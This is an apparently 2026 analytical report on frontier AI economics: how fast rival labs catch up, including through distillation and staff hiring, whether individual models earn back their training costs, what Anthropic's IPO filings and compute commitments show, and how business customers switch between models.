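Published research helps rivals catch up sooner. By mid-2024 every major lab was publishing work on letting models compute for longer before they answer, so OpenAI's rivals already knew the general idea behind o1-preview. When OpenAI released the model, its rivals learned that the idea worked. DeepSeek R1 passed o1-preview on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) 130 days after that release.

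If followers depend on publications, they should take longer to catch up when leaders publish less. The labs have become more secretive, and open-weight models took longer to match the records of 2025 than those of 2024. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence, because there were so few records in each year. AI may also be making published work easier to reuse. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost solved the benchmark 15 months later. This ability helps a follower only when the leader has published its code.

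Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. In 2023 a group of researchers left Meta to build Mistral, and by December its Mixtral 8x7B had beaten Meta's best model, Llama 2 70B, by 4.5 points. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released before that hiring, was 11.6 points behind the frontier, while its first Muse model, released in April 2026, was six points behind. Hiring probably helped both Mistral and Meta, but Meta had also published a lot about Llama that anyone could use, and it was spending heavily on chips when it built Muse.

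Labs also buy chips from the same few makers and training tasks from some of the same data companies. They buy from each other too. Liberty cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, so some of Anthropic's progress helps a competitor do its work. If suppliers spread advances, followers should catch up fastest where good training tasks are easiest to buy. The lag has shrunk most in coding, which fits that prediction, but coding is also easy to grade automatically, so followers might have caught up there first anyway.

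Computing power explains less about which labs keep up. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Yet in the summer of 2026 the leading Chinese labs were no further behind than Google, Meta or SpaceXAI. National totals are only a rough guide to the computing power a lab can use, since it can rent chips abroad, but something other than the number of chips must be helping the Chinese labs.

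Another suggestion is that leading labs now test their models for longer before release, which gives rivals more time to catch up. If so, the delay between finishing a model and releasing it should have grown. Cloutier and colleagues find that GPT-4 was finished 218 days before it came out. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume for the sake of argument, Fable 5 came out 114 days later. The later delay is shorter, which is evidence against the suggestion, but two models can't establish a trend.

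### Distillation

Distillation is the most disputed explanation for why rivals catch up quickly. A developer trains its own model, the student, on answers from a stronger one, the teacher. The student can learn the teacher's style, its way of setting out a solution and much of its skill at the kinds of task those answers cover. This is often much cheaper than having the student find good solutions by trial and error.

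Training a student model on a teacher's answers doesn't give a lab the teacher's weights, the tasks and grading programs used to train the teacher, or the know-how to build its successor. The student's skill may not extend to problems unlike those it trained on. If it has seen mostly polished answers, it has also had little practice recovering from its own mistakes, a skill that matters more on long tasks. If its base model is weak, the student may imitate the form of an expert answer without being able to work one out.

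Three American labs have complained about rivals doing this. Fast Company Middle East reports that Google accused an unnamed actor of prompting Gemini more than 100,000 times to extract its reasoning, and that OpenAI told US lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek had trained models on the outputs of American ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. All three labs compete with the companies they accuse, and the account records behind their claims are not public.

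DeepSeek has denied that R1 learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. In material published with its 2025 paper in *Nature*, the company acknowledged that its pre-training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its base model could have learned from them indirectly. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be certain that the denial was true, but he thought it plausible because other teams had since got similar results without using OpenAI's outputs.

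The distillation that Google and Anthropic allege involved too little data to replace pre-training. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens per exchange, Google's 100,000 prompts would yield a billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the 14.8 trillion used to pre-train DeepSeek V3. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would yield about 1%. But post-training needs far less data, and DeepSeek used only about 4% of V3's computing time on the stages after pre-training. A few million good examples could make a large difference in post-training.

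DeepSeek passed o1-preview within five months, even though OpenAI showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek may still have used OpenAI's final answers, but this suggests that a capable lab can learn to train reasoning models without copying a leader's reasoning.

A follower's release date is even weaker evidence of copying. Fast Company Middle East reports that Z.AI released GLM-5, which many people saw as a cheap alternative to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, within a week of Opus's release. The article adds that nothing suggests GLM-5 borrowed from Opus, and six days would be very little time to collect answers, train on them and test the result. GLM-5 also had not caught up with Opus, scoring nearly nine points lower, at a level OpenAI had passed ten months earlier.

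Longpre thinks labs can't fully prevent distillation, since competitors will always study a new model and try to reproduce its best features. That is probably right for any model on general sale, so distillation will probably continue, but no published estimate settles how many months it takes off the lag.

### Direct evidence and inference from timing

| Proposed cause | Direct evidence | What remains an inference |
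|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Large gains on a shared base in 2025 | That the leading models of 2026 often share a base |
| Computing power | Growth in new capacity | That it shortened the release interval |
| AI-assisted research | The labs' own counts of agent use | Its effect on release dates |
| Smaller steps | Anthropic's gain per release | That the lab chose to release sooner |
| Published methods | Research on reasoning before o1-preview | How much time it saved DeepSeek |
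| Movement of staff | Mistral's and Meta's results after hiring | That the hires caused the improvement |
| Shared suppliers | Purchases from the same companies | That they explain the shorter lag in coding |
| Distillation | Account records that only the accusers have seen | How much the followers' models gained |

Post-training and smaller steps are the best-supported explanations, because outsiders can check the scores. Much of the evidence for AI-assisted research as a cause comes from what the labs choose to disclose. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls these disclosures patchy and finds too little evidence to measure or forecast automated research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their computing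 power. If several labs reported these figures regularly, outsiders could check whether releases speed up after either changes.

Access to a lab's internal data hasn't yet settled how much AI is speeding up its research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators examined non-public evidence on this question. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers".

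## Working out whether a model earns back its cost

More frequent releases give each model less time to earn back its cost. That would be ruinous if every model had to pay for itself before a better one appeared, but a lab can sell the better model to the same customers. Whether short leads make models unprofitable therefore depends on what a lab counts as a model's cost and on whether the lab or a competitor sells the replacement.

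### The payback calculation

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for a lab is mostly the computing power that runs the model. A model has paid for itself when

revenue per month × gross margin, summed over its useful life ≥ training cost + its share of research

A model's useful life is how long customers keep paying for it, which can be much longer than its time in first place. GPT-5 led the ECI for 61 days but was OpenAI's main model for about four months. The share of research costs to assign to a model is the hardest part to estimate, because each new model also builds on the lab's failed experiments and older models.

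Suppose a model costs $5 billion, including its share of research, and earns $750 million a month in margin. If sales stay level, it pays for itself in 6.7 months. If sales instead halve every six weeks (1.38 months), the most it can ever earn is

$750 million × 1.38 / ln 2 ≈ $1.5 billion

| Time since release | Margin earned, steady sales | Margin earned, sales halving every six weeks |
|---|---|---|
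| 6 weeks | $1.0 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 12 weeks | $2.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 24 weeks | $4.1 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 52 weeks | $9.0 billion | $1.5 billion |

The second model never earns back its cost on its own, however long it stays on sale. It recovers 30% of the cost, nearly all of it in the first six months. It would break even only if its sales took at least 4.6 months to halve.

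The result changes if customers who leave a model move to the same lab's next one. Suppose enough of them do to hold the lab's total margin at $750 million a month, or $9 billion a year. If the lab reworks the same base model four times that year at $1 billion each, it spends $9 billion in all, including $5 billion on the original model, and breaks even. If each of the four successors costs $5 billion instead, it spends $25 billion and loses $16 billion. To make a profit in this example, the lab has to keep its customers and spend less on development than the margin they bring in.

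In the break-even case, the first model still appears to lose $3.5 billion if its sales are counted separately. But without it, the lab would have had no customers to carry over to the second model.

### Profitable models, unprofitable company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued since 2025 that labs lose money overall even though their individual models are profitable. He made the case to John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, on the podcast Cheeky Pint. The Decoder quotes his summary: "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year."

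*AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* discusses a case in which each model returns twice its training cost, but training costs rise from $100 million to $1 billion to $10 billion. The $100 million model brings in $200 million while the lab is spending $1 billion on the next one, so the company's accounts show a loss of $800 million.

Amodei gave different numbers in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). In his example, a model that cost $1 billion to train last year earns $4 billion this year and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. This year the lab also spends $10 billion training the model's successor. He stressed that the figures were stylized and not Anthropic's own.

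The argument can be written in two lines. Let C be the cost of the current model, r the gross profit it earns per dollar of that cost, and g the cost of the next model as a multiple of the current one. Then

profit on the model = (r − 1) × C

company's result = (r − g) × C

In the February example r is 3 and g is 10, so the model makes a $2 billion profit and the company loses $7 billion. Amodei's claim that the model is profitable while the company loses money holds whenever r is between 1 and g. With r at 3, the company breaks even when the next model costs three times as much as the current one, and makes a profit when it costs less than that. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year.

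The value of r depends on how long the model sells. If the $3 billion of gross profit arrives evenly over a year, the model earns back its $1 billion after four months. If sales ended after 48 days, the typical stay at the top of the ECI, it would recover only about 40%. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* raises a similar objection, that the return might not materialize if open-weight models caught up within six months. Open-weight models took a median of 7.6 months to match the records of 2025, by which time Amodei's model would have earned back nearly twice its cost. So the model in his example could still earn back its cost at the catch-up lags measured so far, but not if customers left as soon as a better model appeared.

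Patel objected that a lab can't treat its next model as optional. If it stopped training, he said, "you'd make profit for two months," but the lab would then lose its margins because it no longer had the best model. In the invented case, where sales halve every six weeks, the old model's total future sales also equal two months of sales at the starting rate.

This is a good objection. If a lab needs a new model just to keep its existing revenue, part of that model's cost is maintenance, and leaving it out overstates the profit on the old one. Amodei accepted that a lab has to keep training, but replied that spending on training can't keep growing several times faster than the economy. Once it levels off, he said, a lab will spend about as much on the next model as on the current one. In the formula, g would fall to 1.

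Patel doubted that r would hold up in that world, because a lab can charge more than its rivals only while its model is better. Amodei compared the labs to cloud computing, where high entry costs have left three or four large companies with moderate profits, and argued that AI models differ more than cloud services do. The comparison is plausible for OpenAI and Anthropic, which were well ahead of other labs in the summer of 2026. It is less convincing for older capabilities, which customers can get from half a dozen labs.

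### Did GPT-5 earn back its cost?

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested the claim on GPT-5 for Epoch AI. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue by model, so they counted everything it sold between the release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and the release of GPT-5.2 on December 11. This "GPT-5 bundle" includes older models and all ChatGPT subscriptions. They published their estimates in January and revised them in March, with a higher figure for the cost of running the models and a lower one for marketing.

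| GPT-5 bundle, August to December 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Computing power to run the models | $4 billion |
| Gross profit | $2 billion |
| Staff, marketing, offices and legal costs | $1.7 billion |
| Research and development, April to August 2025 | $5 billion |

The gross margin was about 30%, with a 90% interval of 25% to 45%. After staff and other running costs, OpenAI roughly broke even before paying for research or giving Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue under an older agreement.

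Sevilla and colleagues counted OpenAI's research spending in the four months between the releases of o3 and GPT-5 as GPT-5's development cost. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for four months and, at $500 million of gross profit a month, recovered about 40% of that cost. It would have needed ten months to recover all of it.

The gross profit depends on how one counts the cost of serving free users, who accounted for 40% to 50% of the computing power OpenAI used to run its models. Counting that cost as a marketing expense would raise the gross profit to between $3.6 billion and $4 billion, still less than $5 billion.

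The development cost is much less certain. Four months of research spending could be too low an estimate, because it leaves out the work on o1 and o3 that GPT-5 built on, or too high, because it includes research for later models and unrelated products. GPT-5 would have paid for itself if its true development cost was $2 billion or less.

Amodei compares a model's sales with the cost of training it, while Sevilla and colleagues compare them with the cost of all the research a lab does over several months, so their study doesn't refute him. GPT-5 could have been profitable by his measure and unprofitable by theirs. Their measure is more useful to an investor, because a lab can't produce the successful training run without paying for the rest of the research.

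Including GPT-5.2 in the bundle improves the result a little. By early March, gross profit had reached about $4 billion against more than $7 billion of development spending, and Sevilla and colleagues thought three more months of sales might close the gap. But OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, so any later sales would have had to cover new development as well. The newest model in any bundle has had the least time to earn revenue.

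### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's filings to go public give audited or company-prepared figures for what Epoch AI had to estimate. The first filing, on October 26, 2026, covered the period to June. An amendment on November 2 added the third quarter, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The operating result below is revenue minus all operating costs, including research.

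| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of only $376 million and spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of it, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. By the second quarter of 2026, it was spending 48 cents per dollar, which is the best evidence that a lab's revenue can grow faster than its compute spending. Anthropic's sales that quarter covered the cost of running its current models and developing the next ones, which is more than Amodei's argument requires. Because research spending was rising, the models on sale had probably cost less to develop than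 their successors were costing, so as a group they were probably earning back their own costs too.

A rough version of Epoch's test gives the same answer. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, leaving a gross profit of $13.9 billion. That covered its $9.7 billion of research and development spending about 1.4 times, compared with 0.4 times for GPT-5. Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing costs alone, but that would mean Anthropic spent more on compute in the first quarter than in the second, so it is probably the whole research budget. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch counted free users' computing as a cost of serving customers, while Anthropic may record some of it elsewhere. But that alone can't explain such a large difference, and OpenAI's result for late 2025 looks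 like a poor guide to Anthropic's in 2026.

The third quarter was worse. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than capacity booked years ahead, and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. The donation charges involved no cash, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The compute is more worrying because total compute costs rose by $4.3 billion between the two quarters while revenue rose by $5.4 billion, which is about 80 cents of compute for each extra dollar of revenue.

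Amodei had told Patel that a lab makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it, because it has to order data centers in advance. The second quarter fits this well, since revenue more than doubled in three months, faster than Anthropic could add computing power. The third quarter shows a case he left out, in which a lab that orders too little rents extra computing power at a high price and loses money even as sales grow.

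Amodei's February example also had no costs apart from compute. He imagined a lab that has $150 billion of revenue, spends $100 billion on the compute to support it, or 67 cents per dollar of revenue, and makes a $50 billion profit. Anthropic spent only 58 cents per dollar on compute in the third quarter and still made a loss, because its other costs came to $7.7 billion. Over the first nine months of 2026 it lost $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. It is close to breaking even while growing very fast, which is better than the example implied, but two quarters don't show what would happen if growth stopped.

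### Competition and useful life in the filings

Anthropic tells investors to expect slower growth and warns that it could have to cut prices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. The company attributes its third-quarter growth to new models and products that increased customer usage, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

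Mowshowitz links the slower growth to a weak period for Anthropic's models, citing complaints about several versions of Opus and the strength of GPT-6 Astra. But if model quality was the problem, it didn't show up in the indexes. Anthropic held first place on the ECI for the first 64 of the quarter's 92 days, and led or shared the lead on the Artificial Analysis index throughout.

According to Azhar, models no more than six months old bring in more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue. The company's growth alone could produce most of that figure, so it doesn't show that a model is nearly worthless after six months. If "current" refers to the third quarter, older models earned at most $3.4 billion. Anthropic's entire revenue two quarters earlier was $4.7 billion, so the older models could have kept almost three quarters of their sales and still made up only a fifth of the total. If "current"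 refers to the second quarter, they need not have lost any sales.

So the 80% figure is compatible with sales that halve in weeks and with sales that barely fall. To calculate the payback on a single model, an investor would need its monthly revenue and the cost of serving it.

### Contracts that outlast the models

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. About $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030 and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes. Some contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic has to pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it.

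The individual contracts are long compared with any lead. Parekh lists about $161 billion of five-year leases for Google's AI chips, supplied through Broadcom. At the recent pace, first place on the ECI would change hands about 37 times in five years. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) found that some of Anthropic's electricity contracts run for 20 years.

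Customers promise far less. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver. Buyers might hesitate to sign longer contracts because the market changes so quickly. "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space," the finance chief of Fireblocks, which sells software for handling digital assets, told Axios (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Anthropic now offers lower prices to businesses that accept multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which reduces the mismatch but gives up some margin.

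The payments due in the year to September 2027 come to $69.8 billion, slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter level. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) projects two revenue paths for those four quarters. If revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter, it totals $193.6 billion, and the payments take up 36% of it. If growth fades quickly, revenue totals $81.7 billion, and the payments take up 85%, which would leave very little for staff and other costs.

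Anthropic could survive a year like that. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the year's payments (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Later years would be harder, because its commitments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year.

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is also not fixed, because it depends on conditions such as a supplier obtaining finance or permits, or comes with a right to terminate. Nearly all of that falls due after September 2027. These terms give Anthropic some protection, but if a supplier can't raise the money, Anthropic may not get capacity it was counting on and could have to rent at short notice again.

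Amodei described the danger to Patel with larger numbers. Data centers take a year or two to build, so a lab has to guess its revenue that far ahead. If he ordered $1 trillion of compute a year on the assumption that revenue would keep growing tenfold, and it grew fivefold instead, Anthropic would go bankrupt. He chose to order less than the most optimistic forecast called for and accept that the company might have to turn customers away.

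### Why compute keeps its value longer than a model

Leased chips can run any model the lab builds for them. If they could run only the model that was leading when the lab signed, a five-year lease would be reckless. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, it could move the chips to the new model or use them for training or experiments. The weights of an overtaken model have no comparable second use, although the lab may keep training from them.

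A lab with a long lease on chips is betting that customers will want its future models. Losing first place for two months hardly affects that bet, but falling a year behind could leave the lab paying for chips with no model worth running on them.

Even then, the lab might be able to rent out its computers. SpaceX owns the lab that makes Grok, whose latest model was about six months behind the frontier in August. In the third quarter, SpaceX received $5.0 billion, more than a third of its revenue, from a single unnamed customer. Cape Fear Advisors says Bloomberg has reported that the customer is Anthropic, and notes that the sum matches Anthropic's short-term compute bill. If the report is right, SpaceX earned billions by renting computers to a competitor with better models.

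A lab that releases a bad model can rent out its spare compute, which pays well at the moment because demand exceeds supply. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* reports that every server Anthropic can switch on sooner could be extremely profitable. Renting out compute would help much less if demand for AI fell everywhere, because many labs would have spare chips at once and rents would drop, while the lease payments stayed the same. Chips also age, and a lab tied to old ones could have to compete with rivals whose newer chips do the same work for less money.

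Anthropic has tried to reduce these risks through Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips for dedicated facilities. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a move towards running its own data centers. Anthropic secures buildings and power early but waits to commit to chips until it knows more about what it needs. Its long commitment is then to the buildings and power, which change least from one model to the next. The company also plans to replace its expensive short-term compute with this capacity, and it can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

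### Falling prices for the same ability

An overtaken model loses margin as well as customers, because newer models offer the same ability at a lower price. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites a 2025 finding by Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 50 a year, ranging from 9 to 900 depending on the task. At the median rate, the price halves about every nine weeks.

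Suppose the hypothetical $5 billion model starts with a gross margin of 70%, earning $750 million a month on sales of $1.07 billion. If the lab halves the price every nine weeks to match competitors, and the cost of running the model stays the same, the margin reaches zero after 3.7 months. By then the model has earned about $1.1 billion, even if it has kept every customer. At the slowest rate of price decline in Epoch's range, the margin reaches zero after 6.6 months and the model earns $2.0 billion, which is still less than half of its $5 billion cost.

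This is harsher than what happens in practice. Labs find cheaper ways to run a model after they release it, and many customers don't look for a better price every month. Epoch's figures also track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, and that model is often smaller and may be worse at everything else.

The price of the best available model has fallen much more slowly. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in early 2023, and Fable 5.2, which is far more capable, costs $8. A lab that keeps improving its models can keep charging a high price for the newest one while the price of the abilities its models had last year falls sharply.

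Anthropic's accounts show that price reductions on new models and contract discounts took only about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, equal to 5% of second-quarter sales. The loss was this small even though customers who pay by usage brought in about 80% of first-half revenue, which Kedrosky (2026) warns in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* exposes the company directly to falling token prices. If all prices had halved every nine weeks, the loss would have been many times larger.

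Sometimes a lab undercuts its own model. Anthropic released Opus 5 just 45 days after Fable 5, and it came close to Fable 5 at half the price. A customer who switched would have had to use twice as many tokens for Anthropic to earn the same revenue. But without the cheaper model, Anthropic might have lost the customer to a rival.

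## Checking whether customers follow the leading model

A customer who stops using a model usually upgrades to a newer one from the same lab, switches to another lab, or trades down to a cheaper model that does the job well enough. First place is worth most if customers switch labs, because each change of leader moves revenue from one lab to another. If they mostly upgrade, a lab can spend months in second place and keep its sales, as long as its next model isn't far behind. If they mostly trade down, even the leading lab loses money, because its best model competes with older and smaller ones at a fraction of the price.

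### Upgrading to the same lab's next model

Vercel runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to models from many labs, so it can see which models they use and when they stop. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a model has a half-life of six weeks in Vercel's data, and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. Sales fell equally fast in the pessimistic payback example.

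The half-life may overstate how much usage a model loses. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that total volume on the gateway grew by 29% in June 2026. At that rate, it grows by 42% in six weeks. If the half-life refers to a model's share of traffic, a model that loses half its share in that time processes only 29% fewer tokens.

Much of the lost traffic probably stays with the same lab. Anthropic replaced its best model three times between April and June, yet its share of spending on the gateway stayed between about 61% and 65%.

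A survey of 150 technical leaders from the year before, by Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, found the same habit. Over the past year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing lab, 23% had not changed models and 11% had switched labs. So six in seven of those who changed models stayed with their lab. Anthropic's users also upgraded quickly. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% were on Sonnet 4, and the share on Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83% to 16%.

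Some customers upgrade much more slowly. Willison lists estimates of what businesses spent on ten Anthropic models in July 2026, based on data from the corporate spending platform Ramp. Opus 4.8, then about two months old, accounted for 44% of that spending. But about 30% went to models that Anthropic had already replaced with newer ones of the same size. That figure excludes Opus 4.8, whose successor arrived on July 24. Businesses spent four times as much on Opus 4.6, released in February, as on Opus 4.7, released in April, so many customers must have skipped an upgrade.

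Retention is the share of a group of new customers who still use a product some months later. In July, Tunguz (2026) put it between the high single digits and about 40% for AI models after five months, compared with about 80% for Facebook and Instagram. The figures for models come from a study by the venture firm a16z and OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to hundreds of models. A half-life of six weeks would leave 8% of customers after five months, at the bottom of that range. But a customer who upgrades to the same lab's newer model counts as lost to the old one, so these figures are a poor guide to how many customers a lab keeps.

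### Switching labs, or adding a second one

Customers are much more likely to stay with a lab than with a particular model. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* found that in January 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were each losing about 4% of their business customers a month. At that rate, 82% would remain after five months.

Anthropic was growing fast at the time, mostly without taking customers from OpenAI. About 79% of its customers also paid OpenAI, and the share of all firms paying both labs had risen from 8% to 16% in a year. Ramp concluded that firms were adding Anthropic as a second supplier.

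By spring, some firms had probably switched vendors as well. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that OpenAI's share of firms fell from 36.8% in December to 32.3% in April, while Anthropic's rose to 34.4%. It also reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had "switched" from another AI vendor, which seems to contradict the January finding.

The two can be partly reconciled. In the spring, 52% of the firms that paid either lab paid both. Given the April shares, that means about 23% of all firms paid both, which is two thirds of Anthropic's customers. So at most a third of Anthropic's customers could have dropped OpenAI, and the 43% must include firms that came from other vendors or kept their old vendor.

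Large companies spread their purchases too. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports an a16z survey of executives at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies. It found that 81% were using or testing three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Vercel reports that the customers with the most traffic on its gateway used more than 30 different models on average.

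A firm with two suppliers can shift spending between them without cancelling either, so cancellations understate how much money moves. But leaving a lab is harder for a firm that has built its software around that lab's tools. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, compared how deeply firms had committed to each lab's tools for building agents. Of 75 firms using OpenAI's tools, 52 had made them their main platform, compared with 17 of the 45 using Anthropic's. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of Anthropic's business would be fairly easy to move.

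Firms that switch mostly cite performance as the reason. Heise's *Changing of the guard* reports that in Menlo's 2025 survey, 61% cited performance and 36% cited price. That supports the case for being first, but only 11% of those surveyed had switched, and price appears to have become more important in 2026.

### Trading down to a cheaper model

Most of the tokens on OpenRouter go to models that score well below the best. Tunguz matched OpenRouter's most-used models to their scores on the Artificial Analysis index from November 2025 to May 2026. About 84% of the tokens went to models that scored more than 10% below the week's best. In one week in August, six models handled 80% of the volume. On average they scored 77% as high as the best model and cost 50 cents per million tokens, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5.

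A small share of tokens can still account for a large share of spending. Suppose the 16% of tokens processed by models near the frontier cost $10 per million and the rest cost 50 cents. Those models would then account for 79% of spending.

Actual spending data show the same imbalance. The open-weight rows below give shares across all the models in each sample, while the Fable 5 and Sol rows give each model's share of its own lab's business.

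| Source and date | Models | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, June 2026 | Open-weight | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel, August 2026 | Open-weight | 56% | 14% |
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Open-weight | 19% | 4% |
| Ramp, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 6% | 11.4% |
| Ramp, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 23% |

*Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports Vercel's August figures. The September figures come from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, based on a survey of almost 400 American decision-makers. In Menlo's data, open models' share of tokens rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) attributes this to the average price of open models, which had fallen by about two thirds to 13 cents per million tokens, while closed models averaged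 about 70 cents.

Vercel's figures are more worrying for the leading labs, because the share of spending on its platform that went to open models more than tripled in two months. Vercel's customers are mostly developers who can change models easily, so their behavior may be an early sign of a wider shift, or it may just be unusual.

Fable 5 is the best test of whether customers will pay extra for the leading model. It led both the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index when it came out on June 9. Within four days, it drew 22 requests on Vercel's gateway for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. A US export-control directive then forced Anthropic to suspend access from June 12 to July 1, which took up 19 of the model's 84 days in first place.

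After Fable 5 returned, businesses bought little of it. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that in July they spent about three quarters as much on it as on Sol. On Ramp's figures, a token from Fable 5 cost about twice as much as the average token from Anthropic's other models, so customers could save a lot by switching to a cheaper one. Sol cost slightly less per token than the rest of what OpenAI sold, so its customers had little reason to switch.

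Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, concluded that Fable 5 had reached the upper limit of what businesses will pay for AI. One month of sales after a long interruption is weak evidence for this. But the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that by August, businesses were spending more on Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5, released on July 24, than on Fable 5. Customers were evidently willing to accept slightly lower quality for half the price.

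Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that some businesses said they had made a cheaper model the default for their staff. The share of tokens going to the labs' top tiers, which Ramp defines as Opus, Fable and Sol, fell from 53% in August to 45% by early September. In October, The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* reported a similar loss of interest among developers.

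The October spending data don't show customers abandoning expensive models. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the top tiers, which now include OpenAI's Astra, took 69.5% of spending that month, up from 67.7%. These tiers are a much broader definition of the frontier than Tunguz's, since they include any Opus model, however far it is behind the leader. The figures show that customers still pay for a lab's better models, though not necessarily for the best one available.

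### Customers missing from the samples

The OpenRouter and Vercel data leave out customers who buy directly from the labs, who probably account for most of the spending. Menlo's figures imply that OpenRouter handles about 164 trillion tokens a week. Even at an average of $2 per million, those tokens would cost about $17 billion a year, or a tenth of the $177 billion that Menlo estimates businesses spend on using AI.

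People who sign up for a gateway tend to want to use several models, so gateway data probably overstate how quickly the average customer switches models and how often it chooses a cheap one. Vercel also values its traffic at list prices, which leaves out the discounts that large customers negotiate.

Ramp's data do include payments made directly to the labs. Its index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a business as an AI adopter in any month it pays for AI (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). But a firm that buys one subscription counts as much as one that spends millions, and firms that get Gemini as part of Google's office software mostly don't count as Google customers. The data on individual models, including Fable 5, come from a smaller group of businesses that leans towards technology companies.

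A different problem with the surveys is that the firms that publish them own shares in the labs. Menlo, which invested in Anthropic, found that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on metered model access in 2025 and OpenAI had 27%. Wang and colleagues work for a16z, which invested in OpenAI, and in January 2026 they put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending at about 56%. They disclose the investment and say they checked the results against outside data. Their survey left out AI coding start-ups, which buy a lot from Anthropic, so the two results could differ even without bias.

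### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI without the top score

No Anthropic model led the ECI for almost 21 months, from September 12, 2024 to June 9, 2026. But Axios reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue from businesses. The table compares the ECI ranking with the share of firms on Ramp that paid each lab. Its starting point is from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*.

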